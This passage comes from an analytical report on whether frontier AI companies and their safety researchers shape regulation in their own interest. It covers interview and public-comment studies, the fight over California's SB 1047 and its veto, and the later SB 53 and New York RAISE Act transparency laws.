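Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table below shows the channels that interviewees mentioned most often, along with donations. The researchers did not sort the channels by type of employee, so the last column is an inference from their definitions.

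| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) | Who mainly carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 | Researchers, executives and lobbying staff |
| Advocacy | Meetings, hearings and other direct persuasion | 13 | Lobbying staff and executives |
| Academic capture | Influencing scholars who then influence officials | 10 | Researchers, and whoever controls the funding |
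| Information management | Choosing what officials find out | 9 | Researchers hold the information; executives control its release |
| Status | Officials' deference to expertise or prestige | 7 | Researchers and executives |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists | 7 | Communications staff |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours to officials | 4 | Executives and lobbying staff |

Lobbying staff do the more visible work, such as private meetings, dinners and campaigns through trade associations. The current congressional staffer said trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

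Safety researchers matter more when officials are defining the problem. Several interviewees worried that company safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for regulation. The former staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know far more than officials do, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. A safety researcher who answers every technical question honestly can still help keep the debate on those details.

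The same staffer remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had fought cybercrime. They gave Congress a mix of useful information and points that suited the company. If safety researchers do the same, an official would have trouble telling the two apart, and the researchers might too.

According to the former staffer, having more technical experts in congressional offices also sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Companies have helped fund some of these positions. The experts might be sympathetic to the industry, or they might notice real flaws in a bill, and either would lead to a milder bill.

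Most of the interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not commercialised their products. That reason soon stopped applying as OpenAI's revenue grew. The other, an economist, said that worries about regulatory barriers to entry made no sense when a training run cost billions of dollars. This argument resembles one in the July 2023 paper on licensing and remains more plausible than the first.

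These answers count against the moat claim, at least for early 2024. Most interviewees also did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. But the table only counts how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how well it worked. The interviewees also saw the companies from outside, so they would have had difficulty noticing when a safety researcher lost an argument with the lobbying staff.

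*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is harsher, describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the tactics identified included lobbying, hiring former policymakers, and retaliating against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers. Researchers who fear retaliation will tell officials less, which would also distort the other evidence.

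### What companies write to regulators

US federal agencies usually invite written public comments when they plan a rule or want information. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from 10 agencies. They removed very short attachments, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and some other files, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against documents they had annotated by hand. Their statistical comparison accounted for the length of each comment and for organisations that commented more than once.

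Business comments cited relatively few sources, which does not fit the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate and civil society groups at more than three times.

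Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at about three times the rate businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggested a division of labour in which companies write informally and their associations make the legal case. A study of only AI companies' own comments would therefore miss some of the arguments they fund through trade associations.

More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and businesses did not do so reliably more than others. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55% of all self-citations, and only 10 of them were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues treated this difference as a lead for further study because it rested on only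 117 business citations.

The team concluded that businesses were acting as issue advocates, who narrow the choice of policies, and civil society groups as honest brokers, who widen it. Citation counts alone can't support that conclusion, because a comment with 40 references may use all of them to argue for a single policy, and the team did not examine how commenters used their sources. The "website" category also included company blog posts and technical reports, where developers publish much of their safety work, so a comment based on a developer's own safety tests could have looked poorly sourced.

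The study provides even less evidence about safety researchers in particular. Its business category included every company that commented, many of which don't train frontier models. A company's comment also represents the company's position, and doesn't show whether the safety team wrote it, approved it or objected to it.

Written comments may not be the main way companies influence policy. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to public comments, they made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups but rejected them.

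### Safety research as a reason to wait

According to the moat claim, safety researchers provide the justification for strict rules that their employers want. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes the opposite danger, that safety research provides a justification for weak rules or none. The paper builds on a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguished avoiding a law from changing it. Wu's example of avoidance was file-sharing software designed to get around copyright, and his main example of change was lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technical safety work can also change the law, by persuading officials that voluntary measures are enough.

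Their main example is evaluations, the tests that developers run to find out what a model can do. Companies voluntarily commit to adding certain safeguards if these tests show that a model has reached a given level of capability. The companies describe the tests as rigorous to make the commitments credible, but they also describe the science of testing as too immature for detailed legislation. Governments, universities and the companies then pay for research to improve the tests, which makes the commitments look more scientific while they remain voluntary.

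Yew and Judge quote companies making both halves of this argument. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that it should help develop "nascent" methods of evaluation. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, Anthropic called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet Anthropic has also described its own evaluations as providing "strong evidence" about a model's skills. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since a test can be good enough to guide a company's decisions but too unreliable to write into law, but they leave the company to decide whether a test is good enough.

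Yew and Judge make a similar argument about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. They argue that using one AI system to check another, as some alignment methods do, can hide the human labour involved and make it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Their example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using AI models to evaluate outputs against written principles. European Parliament documents described the method as ensuring that an AI follows those principles. Yew and Judge object that this description treats compliance as built into the system and lets that replace human oversight.

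They accept that the techniques may protect people. The argument also holds if researchers are sincere. A safety researcher who believes that evaluations need another two years of work could say so to a senator's aide, and the company's lobbyists could then use the remark to oppose a bill that the researcher supports.

A defender of safety research can reply that regulation depends on it. A legislature can't sensibly require models to pass a test that nobody has designed, and the July 2023 paper on licensing relied on the same kinds of evaluation. Schuett and colleagues describe four steps from company practice to law: companies try different methods, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and governments write the standards into law. On this view, voluntary testing is an early stage of regulation. The science may also be immature, and if it is, a researcher who says so is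 giving accurate advice, even if it suits the employer.

This is a good reply to the claim that evaluations are merely a delaying tactic. It doesn't fully answer Yew and Judge, because the last step isn't guaranteed and a company can always ask for more research before it happens. But their evidence shows only what companies asked for, not that any legislature held back as a result.

Companies' behavior as the tests improve is better evidence. A developer that meant "not yet" should become more willing to accept binding standards over time, but OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed mandatory safety tests in 2023 and had turned against them by 2025.

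## California's SB 1047: companies against, some of their staff in favour

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to reduce the risk that the largest AI models would cause a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it that September. In 2023 a company could praise the idea of licensing without committing itself to anything. SB 1047 passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature to become law, so a company that supported it might soon have had to obey it.

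### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on computing. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation, so a start-up that trained cheap models would have stayed outside the law even if computing power became much cheaper.

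The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". One was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A third was the same level of casualties or damage caused by a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

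The bill would have required a developer to write a safety plan, called a safety and security protocol, before training a covered model. The plan would have had to describe how the company would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The company would have had to publish the plan, minus any trade secrets, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. It would also have had to be able to stop training and switch off every copy of the model it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

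Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, supported the bill as "the bare minimum" and pointed out that no company would need a government agency's permission to train a model. A developer would decide for itself whether its model was safe enough, and might later have to defend that decision in court, where the test would be whether it had taken "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases.

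The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that it was breaking these rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not punish them for doing so. Existing law mainly protected people who reported lawbreaking, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, and much of what worried AI company staff was legal.

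Staff helped bring about the bill's whistleblower clauses. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google publicly called for better protection for whistleblowers. Shortly afterwards the Assembly's privacy committee recommended expanding the clauses. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she had helped add them because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled by non-disclosure agreements. Meta, Microsoft and Google hardly mentioned whistleblowing in their long letters to lawmakers.

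In August, legislators removed several of the provisions that companies disliked most. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in the summer would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the system. The amendments dropped this office and gave some of its powers to an existing agency. Executives would no longer have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent a model from causing a catastrophe, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not, a standard closer to a guarantee. The state would no longer be able to seek large penalties for most violations that had not led to harm or an imminent threat. One change made the bill stricter by bringing the first annual audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

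The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it by 30 to 9 the next day.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI (2024) formally opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely, but that the federal government should regulate them. His two main reasons were that federal agencies have the expertise needed to protect against chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which states mostly lack, and that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

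Kwon's letter did not say which of the bill's tests or safeguards OpenAI considered unworkable. It listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, and described one as backing the new US AI Safety Institute, another as widening access to research resources, and the third as funding AI education. None of those purposes involves stopping a company from releasing a dangerous model.

A safety researcher could sincerely prefer federal rules, because people who understand how a terrorist might make a nerve agent often work for the federal government, and some of what they know is secret. But a state law in 2024 would not have ruled out a federal one later, because Congress can override state laws. The practical choice that year was between SB 1047 and no binding American rules on catastrophic risk from AI.

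Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported. Its registered position was "oppose unless amended". Meta registered only "concerns", which understated its opposition. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, had written to Wiener in June that the bill would deter innovation and discourage companies from releasing open-source models.

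Meta's objection was more specific than OpenAI's. It concerned the bill's requirement that developers take reasonable care to ensure that modified copies of their models, as well as the originals, did not pose an unreasonable risk. Like the 2023 licensing proposals, this would have been hardest on companies that published their models, and Meta's Llama models had been downloaded more than 300 million times. Under the amended bill, Meta would not have had to shut down copies held by other people, but a court might still have considered whether it should have published the model at all.

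### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

On 23 July Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, wrote to the Assembly that the company did not support the bill as it stood. It promised support only if legislators made all the changes it requested (Anthropic, 2024). The main requests are listed below, with what happened to each in the final bill.

| Request in July | Result in August |
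|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Before any harm, enforce only the duty to have an honest safety plan and follow it, and act on imminent catastrophic risks | Partly granted; the Attorney General could still ask a court to order a company to comply |
| Let courts consider the quality of the safety plan after a catastrophe | Granted |
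| Cover companies that adapt another's model only above $10 million or 10% of its original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million minimum granted, without the 10% alternative |
| Delete the clause on other harms of similar gravity | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Refused |
| Drop the duty of cloud companies to check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Refused |
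| Narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | Refused |

Anthropic favoured waiting until harm occurred because, it argued, nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and applying it to a product launch for the first time still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state office with no experience of building models might require the wrong things. It preferred to let companies write their own plans and hold them partly liable if a poor plan contributed to a disaster.

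Dempsey defended that liability by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, because it could not have prevented the misuse. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help, so Dempsey argued that it has a duty to look into catastrophic misuses and take reasonable steps against them.

Liability after the event is a weak deterrent when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion releases a model that causes $20 billion of damage. It can lose no more than $1 billion, so if it thinks only of its own losses, it will spend too little on prevention. In its July letter, Anthropic proposed keeping some enforcement for imminent catastrophic risks, but much less than the bill provided for. It also asked for looser rules on whistleblowers and reporting deadlines.

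Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter to Wiener. Anthropic (2024) now judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". Amodei described the new version as about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had proposed, and called the burden on "companies like ours" feasible. He agreed with OpenAI that federal rules might in theory be best for national security risks but, unlike OpenAI, concluded that California should not wait, because he doubted Congress would act in time.

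In this letter, Amodei set out the bill's advantages and drawbacks and left the decision to Governor Newsom. He never asked Newsom to sign it, although people often describe the letter as an endorsement. Tran and colleagues' "honest broker" would behave this way, but the approach also spared Anthropic from having to campaign for a bill that most of its industry opposed.

Anthropic's influence on the amendments is hard to measure. Many other critics also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, and in July Wiener had told an audience at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that he was open to doing so. Anthropic was unusual among large developers in sending detailed changes along with a promise of support.

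### Musk, the investors and the trade groups

Elon Musk wrote on social media that the bill was a tough call but that, "all things considered, I think California should probably pass" it, Digital Trends reported. His company xAI was training models large enough to be covered, so he was supporting a burden on his own business. But he was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, which had more to lose from regulation than xAI because it had many more customers. His support is therefore weaker evidence of concern for safety than the same statement from someone who didn't stand to gain from harm to a rival.

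Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm behind the best-known version of the moat claim, led the opposition from investors. It wrote to Wiener on 2 August, before the amendments, that the bill would burden start-ups despite the $100 million threshold, because even early-stage AI companies routinely had training costs above that amount (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). As evidence, it said that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, and a start-up can spend that money on several models over several years.

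Other arguments in the letter were stronger. Under the version of the bill it addressed, a company that adapted a covered model could fall under the law however little it spent. Company officers would have had to swear to predictions about harms that no one could measure well. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant up to $10 million and then $30 million. The August amendments dealt with the first two complaints and partly addressed the third. The firm's worry about open-source models remained, since start-ups that built on Llama would suffer if Meta stopped publishing new versions.

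Business groups continued to oppose the bill after the changes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called it premature and said it duplicated federal work. A coalition including NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom asked for a veto (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). In their letter, the signatories accepted that supporters had made amendments in good faith (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024). Their remaining objection was that the bill regulated model development at all.

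### The employees' letter

On 9 September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other developers published a statement supporting it. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. The point about feasibility was more useful to Newsom, because companies and investors were telling him the bill's requirements were unworkable, and some of the signatories had done this kind of testing.

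Counts of the signatories range from 113 to the "around 120" in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. One press report said 37 of them worked at the time for companies that opposed the bill. If that is right, just under a third of the signatories were publicly disagreeing with their employer. The other 76 or more had left such companies or worked for firms that were not opposing it, such as Anthropic and xAI.

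The best-known signatories belong to the larger group. Axios named three of them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in 2023. Jan Leike had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, but by September he worked at Anthropic. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose owner had already endorsed the bill. None of the three contradicted a current employer by signing, though they might have annoyed former colleagues.

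The number of safety researchers among the signatories is less clear. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) counted "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" among the bill's supporters, although many had already left. Neither that release nor Axios gave totals for current staff, safety staff or people who withheld their names. The release offered journalists interviews with three former OpenAI employees. Cullen O'Keefe had led policy research there, and Jeffrey Wu and William Saunders had led safety research teams. People who had done safety work were therefore prominent among the bill's supporters, but most of those known had changed employers before they spoke.

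The 37 signatories were a small share of the industry. Even if all of them had worked at OpenAI, they would have made up about 2% of its roughly 1,700 employees. Google and Meta together employed about 250,000 people, most of whom did not work on AI. A better comparison would be with the number of safety researchers at the three companies, which was far smaller. The signatories may have been a substantial part of that group if most of them did safety work, but if most were ordinary engineers, the letter is weak evidence of what safety researchers thought.

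Still, 37 people publicly opposed their own employers on a particular bill because they wanted stricter regulation. This supports the claim that staff favour stricter rules than their companies do, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety-minded employees merely repeat the company line, but it does not show what their colleagues thought.

Any divergence was much smaller at Anthropic, where a researcher who signed was asking Newsom to approve a bill that Amodei had already called probably beneficial.

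### Two former OpenAI researchers

The sharpest criticism of a company position came from Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI. Saunders had studied the inner workings of models, and Kokotajlo had been a governance researcher. On 22 August, the day after OpenAI announced its opposition, they wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders that they were "disappointed but not surprised" (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*). They said they had joined the company to make its systems safe and left because they no longer trusted it to do so.

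In reply to OpenAI's arguments, they said the federal bills it favoured would not protect whistleblowers or stop the release of a dangerous product. They saw little sense in waiting for Congress when its leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation. They argued that OpenAI's warning about an exodus from California was not credible, because the company had threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act and then stayed. They also said OpenAI had already promised to do most of what SB 1047 required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul.

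The last argument best explains OpenAI's opposition. If the company was already keeping its promises, the extra cost of testing would have been modest. Beyond those promises, the bill required an outside audit, allowed the Attorney General to sue, and made the company liable if it had been careless. Saunders and Kokotajlo took OpenAI's resistance as a reason to doubt its commitments. But a company that fully intended to keep them might also resist, because a court could later disagree with it about what counted as reasonable care.

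Saunders and Kokotajlo were less critical of Anthropic than of OpenAI. They said Anthropic had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial, whereas OpenAI had chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses". But they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested. They did not specify which ones, though they put great weight on whistleblower protection, which Anthropic had tried to narrow.

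Kokotajlo also told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that OpenAI's safety procedures required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly, but he thought the bill did not go far enough.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company strongly disagreed with this account of its position. They pointed to federal bills OpenAI had endorsed and repeated that the federal government should regulate frontier AI safety because it is important to national security. On whistleblowers, OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to raise concerns, including with government agencies, and that it had stopped imposing non-disparagement terms on departing employees.

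Both men were former employees with a grievance, and OpenAI's defenders could fairly say the men no longer knew what its safety staff thought. But they had criticised the company before the bill's final weeks, and they based their arguments largely on public documents that Newsom's staff could check.

### Scientists and employees who opposed the bill

Opponents had their own letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which listed 228 signatories by mid-September, though at least four people appear twice. Most were founders, investors and academics. Five gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as their employer, including Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Oleksii Kuchaiev, who directed work on AI model alignment at the chip maker Nvidia, is the only signatory whose listed job title mentions alignment.

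Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University. He was also Meta's chief AI scientist, and Meta had been arguing against the bill since June. He had held similar opinions about open-source AI for years, so he was probably giving his own opinion, but the list did not show that Meta agreed with him.

The five who signed the letter against the bill risked little with their employers, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it too. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than those of the 37 who supported the bill. This does not make their arguments worse, and several objections in the letter had little to do with profit.

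Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that the bill would kill open-source models that researchers need, including for work on AI safety. Academics cannot afford to train a $100 million model, so they study models that companies publish. If Meta had stopped publishing its models, outside safety research would have depended more on access that companies could refuse. Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted the state to regulate uses of AI and leave developers free to publish models.

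Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that a reasonable care standard would discourage companies from trying new safety methods. Courts often judge care by what other companies do, so a developer would be safest copying everyone else's precautions and would take a legal risk by trying a new and possibly better method. He predicted a "monoculture" in AI safety, in which every company could make the same mistake. Anthropic hoped that letting companies decide the content of their safety plans would instead encourage experiments. Nobody could know which effect the law would have without seeing how courts applied it.

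Eric Auld of Together AI, a company that hosts open models, said that he was "not dogmatic" but thought the bill premature, because the right safety standards were still unknown and probably differed between applications. Anthropic had made a similar point about best practices in July, and informed people who shared this uncertainty could still disagree about the bill.

### Did large companies want a moat?

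Some signatories of the veto letter called the bill regulatory capture. Shivani Mitra, the chief executive of Nous Research, which develops open-source models, described it as an attempt by "powerful monopolies". This is hard to reconcile with who supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had the most money and lawyers, opposed it. The two large developers that accepted it, Anthropic and xAI, were younger companies trying to catch up.

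Andreessen Horowitz argued in a single letter that the bill's certification rules would handicap start-ups "to the benefit of big tech" and that nearly every major developer had concerns about the bill. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the large companies misunderstood their own interests or the benefit to them was smaller than the firm believed.

The bill's exemptions suggest that it would have given large companies a smaller advantage. As the earlier example of a $10 million compliance cost showed, exempting small firms removes most of the advantage that a large company gets from a fixed cost. Under SB 1047, a start-up with a $20 million model would have owed nothing, while a frontier developer would have paid for audits, planning and legal advice. Liability also costs rich defendants the most, because Google would have to pay a $500 million claim that would bankrupt a small company.

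Because SB 1047 spared small developers, it would have done little to keep them out of the market, and a company that wanted protection from them would have had no reason to support it. The large companies' opposition therefore refutes only the claim that they welcome any strict rule, which few careful critics make. They might still have supported a bill with the same duties and no exemptions, but their lobbying against the early European drafts, which had burdened small providers too, suggests that they would not.

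A subtler reply is that the large companies wanted a weaker federal rule that would also shield them from the states. OpenAI's letter fits this well. In it, the company asked for federal regulation in general, supported bills that put few limits on developers, and compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which are regulated mainly by the federal government. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta supported federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject.

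If that was the plan, it served the companies' interest in avoiding cost and liability. It would not have given them an advantage over start-ups, which would have enjoyed the same protection from state laws. It would still count as capture under Wei and colleagues' broader definition, which includes industry influence against regulation. On this reading, the safety employees who signed the September letter were working against their employers' strategy, because they were asking a state to act while OpenAI was telling states not to.

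Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. Requiring every large developer to have a safety plan would have cost it little, since it already had one, and might have embarrassed competitors that did not. But Anthropic also accepted audits and liability for catastrophes, which could have cost it a lot. Its requests to narrow the whistleblower clauses and lengthen the reporting deadline look like ordinary corporate self-protection.

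### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also rejected the main argument in OpenAI's letter, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

His main objection was that the bill's thresholds covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring how people used a system. A large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, while a small one that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data would face none. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems could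 do.

Taken literally, Newsom's first objection implied that the law should cover more companies, including the start-ups whose founders had asked him for a veto. Wiener complained in the sponsors' release that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed this advice while the text could still be changed.

Newsom did not mention the employees' letter, and his reasons did not closely follow any company's. But he opened his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and in May he had publicly warned against overregulation. The industry and former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had also lobbied him intensely. It is unclear from his message how much any of this influenced him.

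He proposed that a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li work out new safeguards for future legislation. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had vocally opposed SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

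## Anthropic's support for transparency laws and the charge of self-interest

The experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 reported in June 2025. Wiener used their recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. In December Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has since said it helped pass both laws. Its position has come closer to what safety advocates want than any other frontier developer's, and it is the company David Sacks accused of regulatory capture.

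### What the two laws require

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), these large developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any important change with a justification within 30 days. Every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

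These catastrophic risks resemble SB 1047's critical harms, but SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers harm from a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

Developers that cross the computing threshold but earn less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish a short report with basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. Like the large developers, they must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must not punish safety employees who report catastrophic risks. A start-up that builds products on another company's model has none of these duties.

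SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's tests or safeguards. A developer with a weak framework complies as long as it publishes the framework, follows it and doesn't mislead anyone about it. Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. When legislators were considering SB 1047, Anthropic asked for the same exclusion and for the 15-day reporting deadline that SB 53 has, but got neither.

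New York's law went through a similar process. The legislature passed a version with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul then proposed replacing it with a near copy of SB 53, and legislators won back some of what she had removed (City & State New York, 2025). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

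The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses nearly the same thresholds as SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), also describes a new state office that can write further rules. Large developers must pay the office's running costs.

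Large developers had already promised much of what SB 53 requires. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, described the law as codifying voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and adopt safety plans. Its reporting deadlines, whistleblower protections and fines went further. A company could previously abandon its safety plan without telling anyone, but SB 53 requires it to publish the change and its reasons.

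### Who supported them and who did not

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after amendments narrowed the bill. The company was the only frontier developer among the bill's registered supporters. As in 2024, it preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Congress.

OpenAI used the patchwork argument to reach the opposite conclusion. In August it urged Newsom to harmonise California's rules with federal and international ones, and to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains a narrower version of this idea, which lets the emergency office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it.

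The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators made changes. One of their complaints was that the bill exempted too many small companies. They wanted it to focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model.

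This appears to fit the moat claim better than anything Anthropic asked for, because associations representing large companies wanted the law to cover smaller companies. But they also asked for lower penalties and 60 days to correct violations, so they were not offering to support a strict law that applied to everyone. Their objection also had merit, since Newsom's experts had warned against thresholds based on developer size too.

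Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also opposed New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised the bill in 2025, before Hochul rewrote it. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed RAISE, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. Anthropic's support for RAISE is therefore weaker evidence that it wanted strict rules than its support for SB 53 is.

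The companies disagreed more sharply about federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported it, though Google also wanted a light federal framework. Anthropic opposed it unless there was an adequate federal replacement. A week before Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

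In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for federal regulation, eight days apart. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had spelled out preemption in much more detail than the testing methods and institutions its plan depended on. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a law at least as strong as the framework's strictest proposals. Even then, Anthropic said, the federal law should override state laws only on the specific functions it covered, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. This last condition makes it unlikely that Anthropic mainly wanted relief from state liability.

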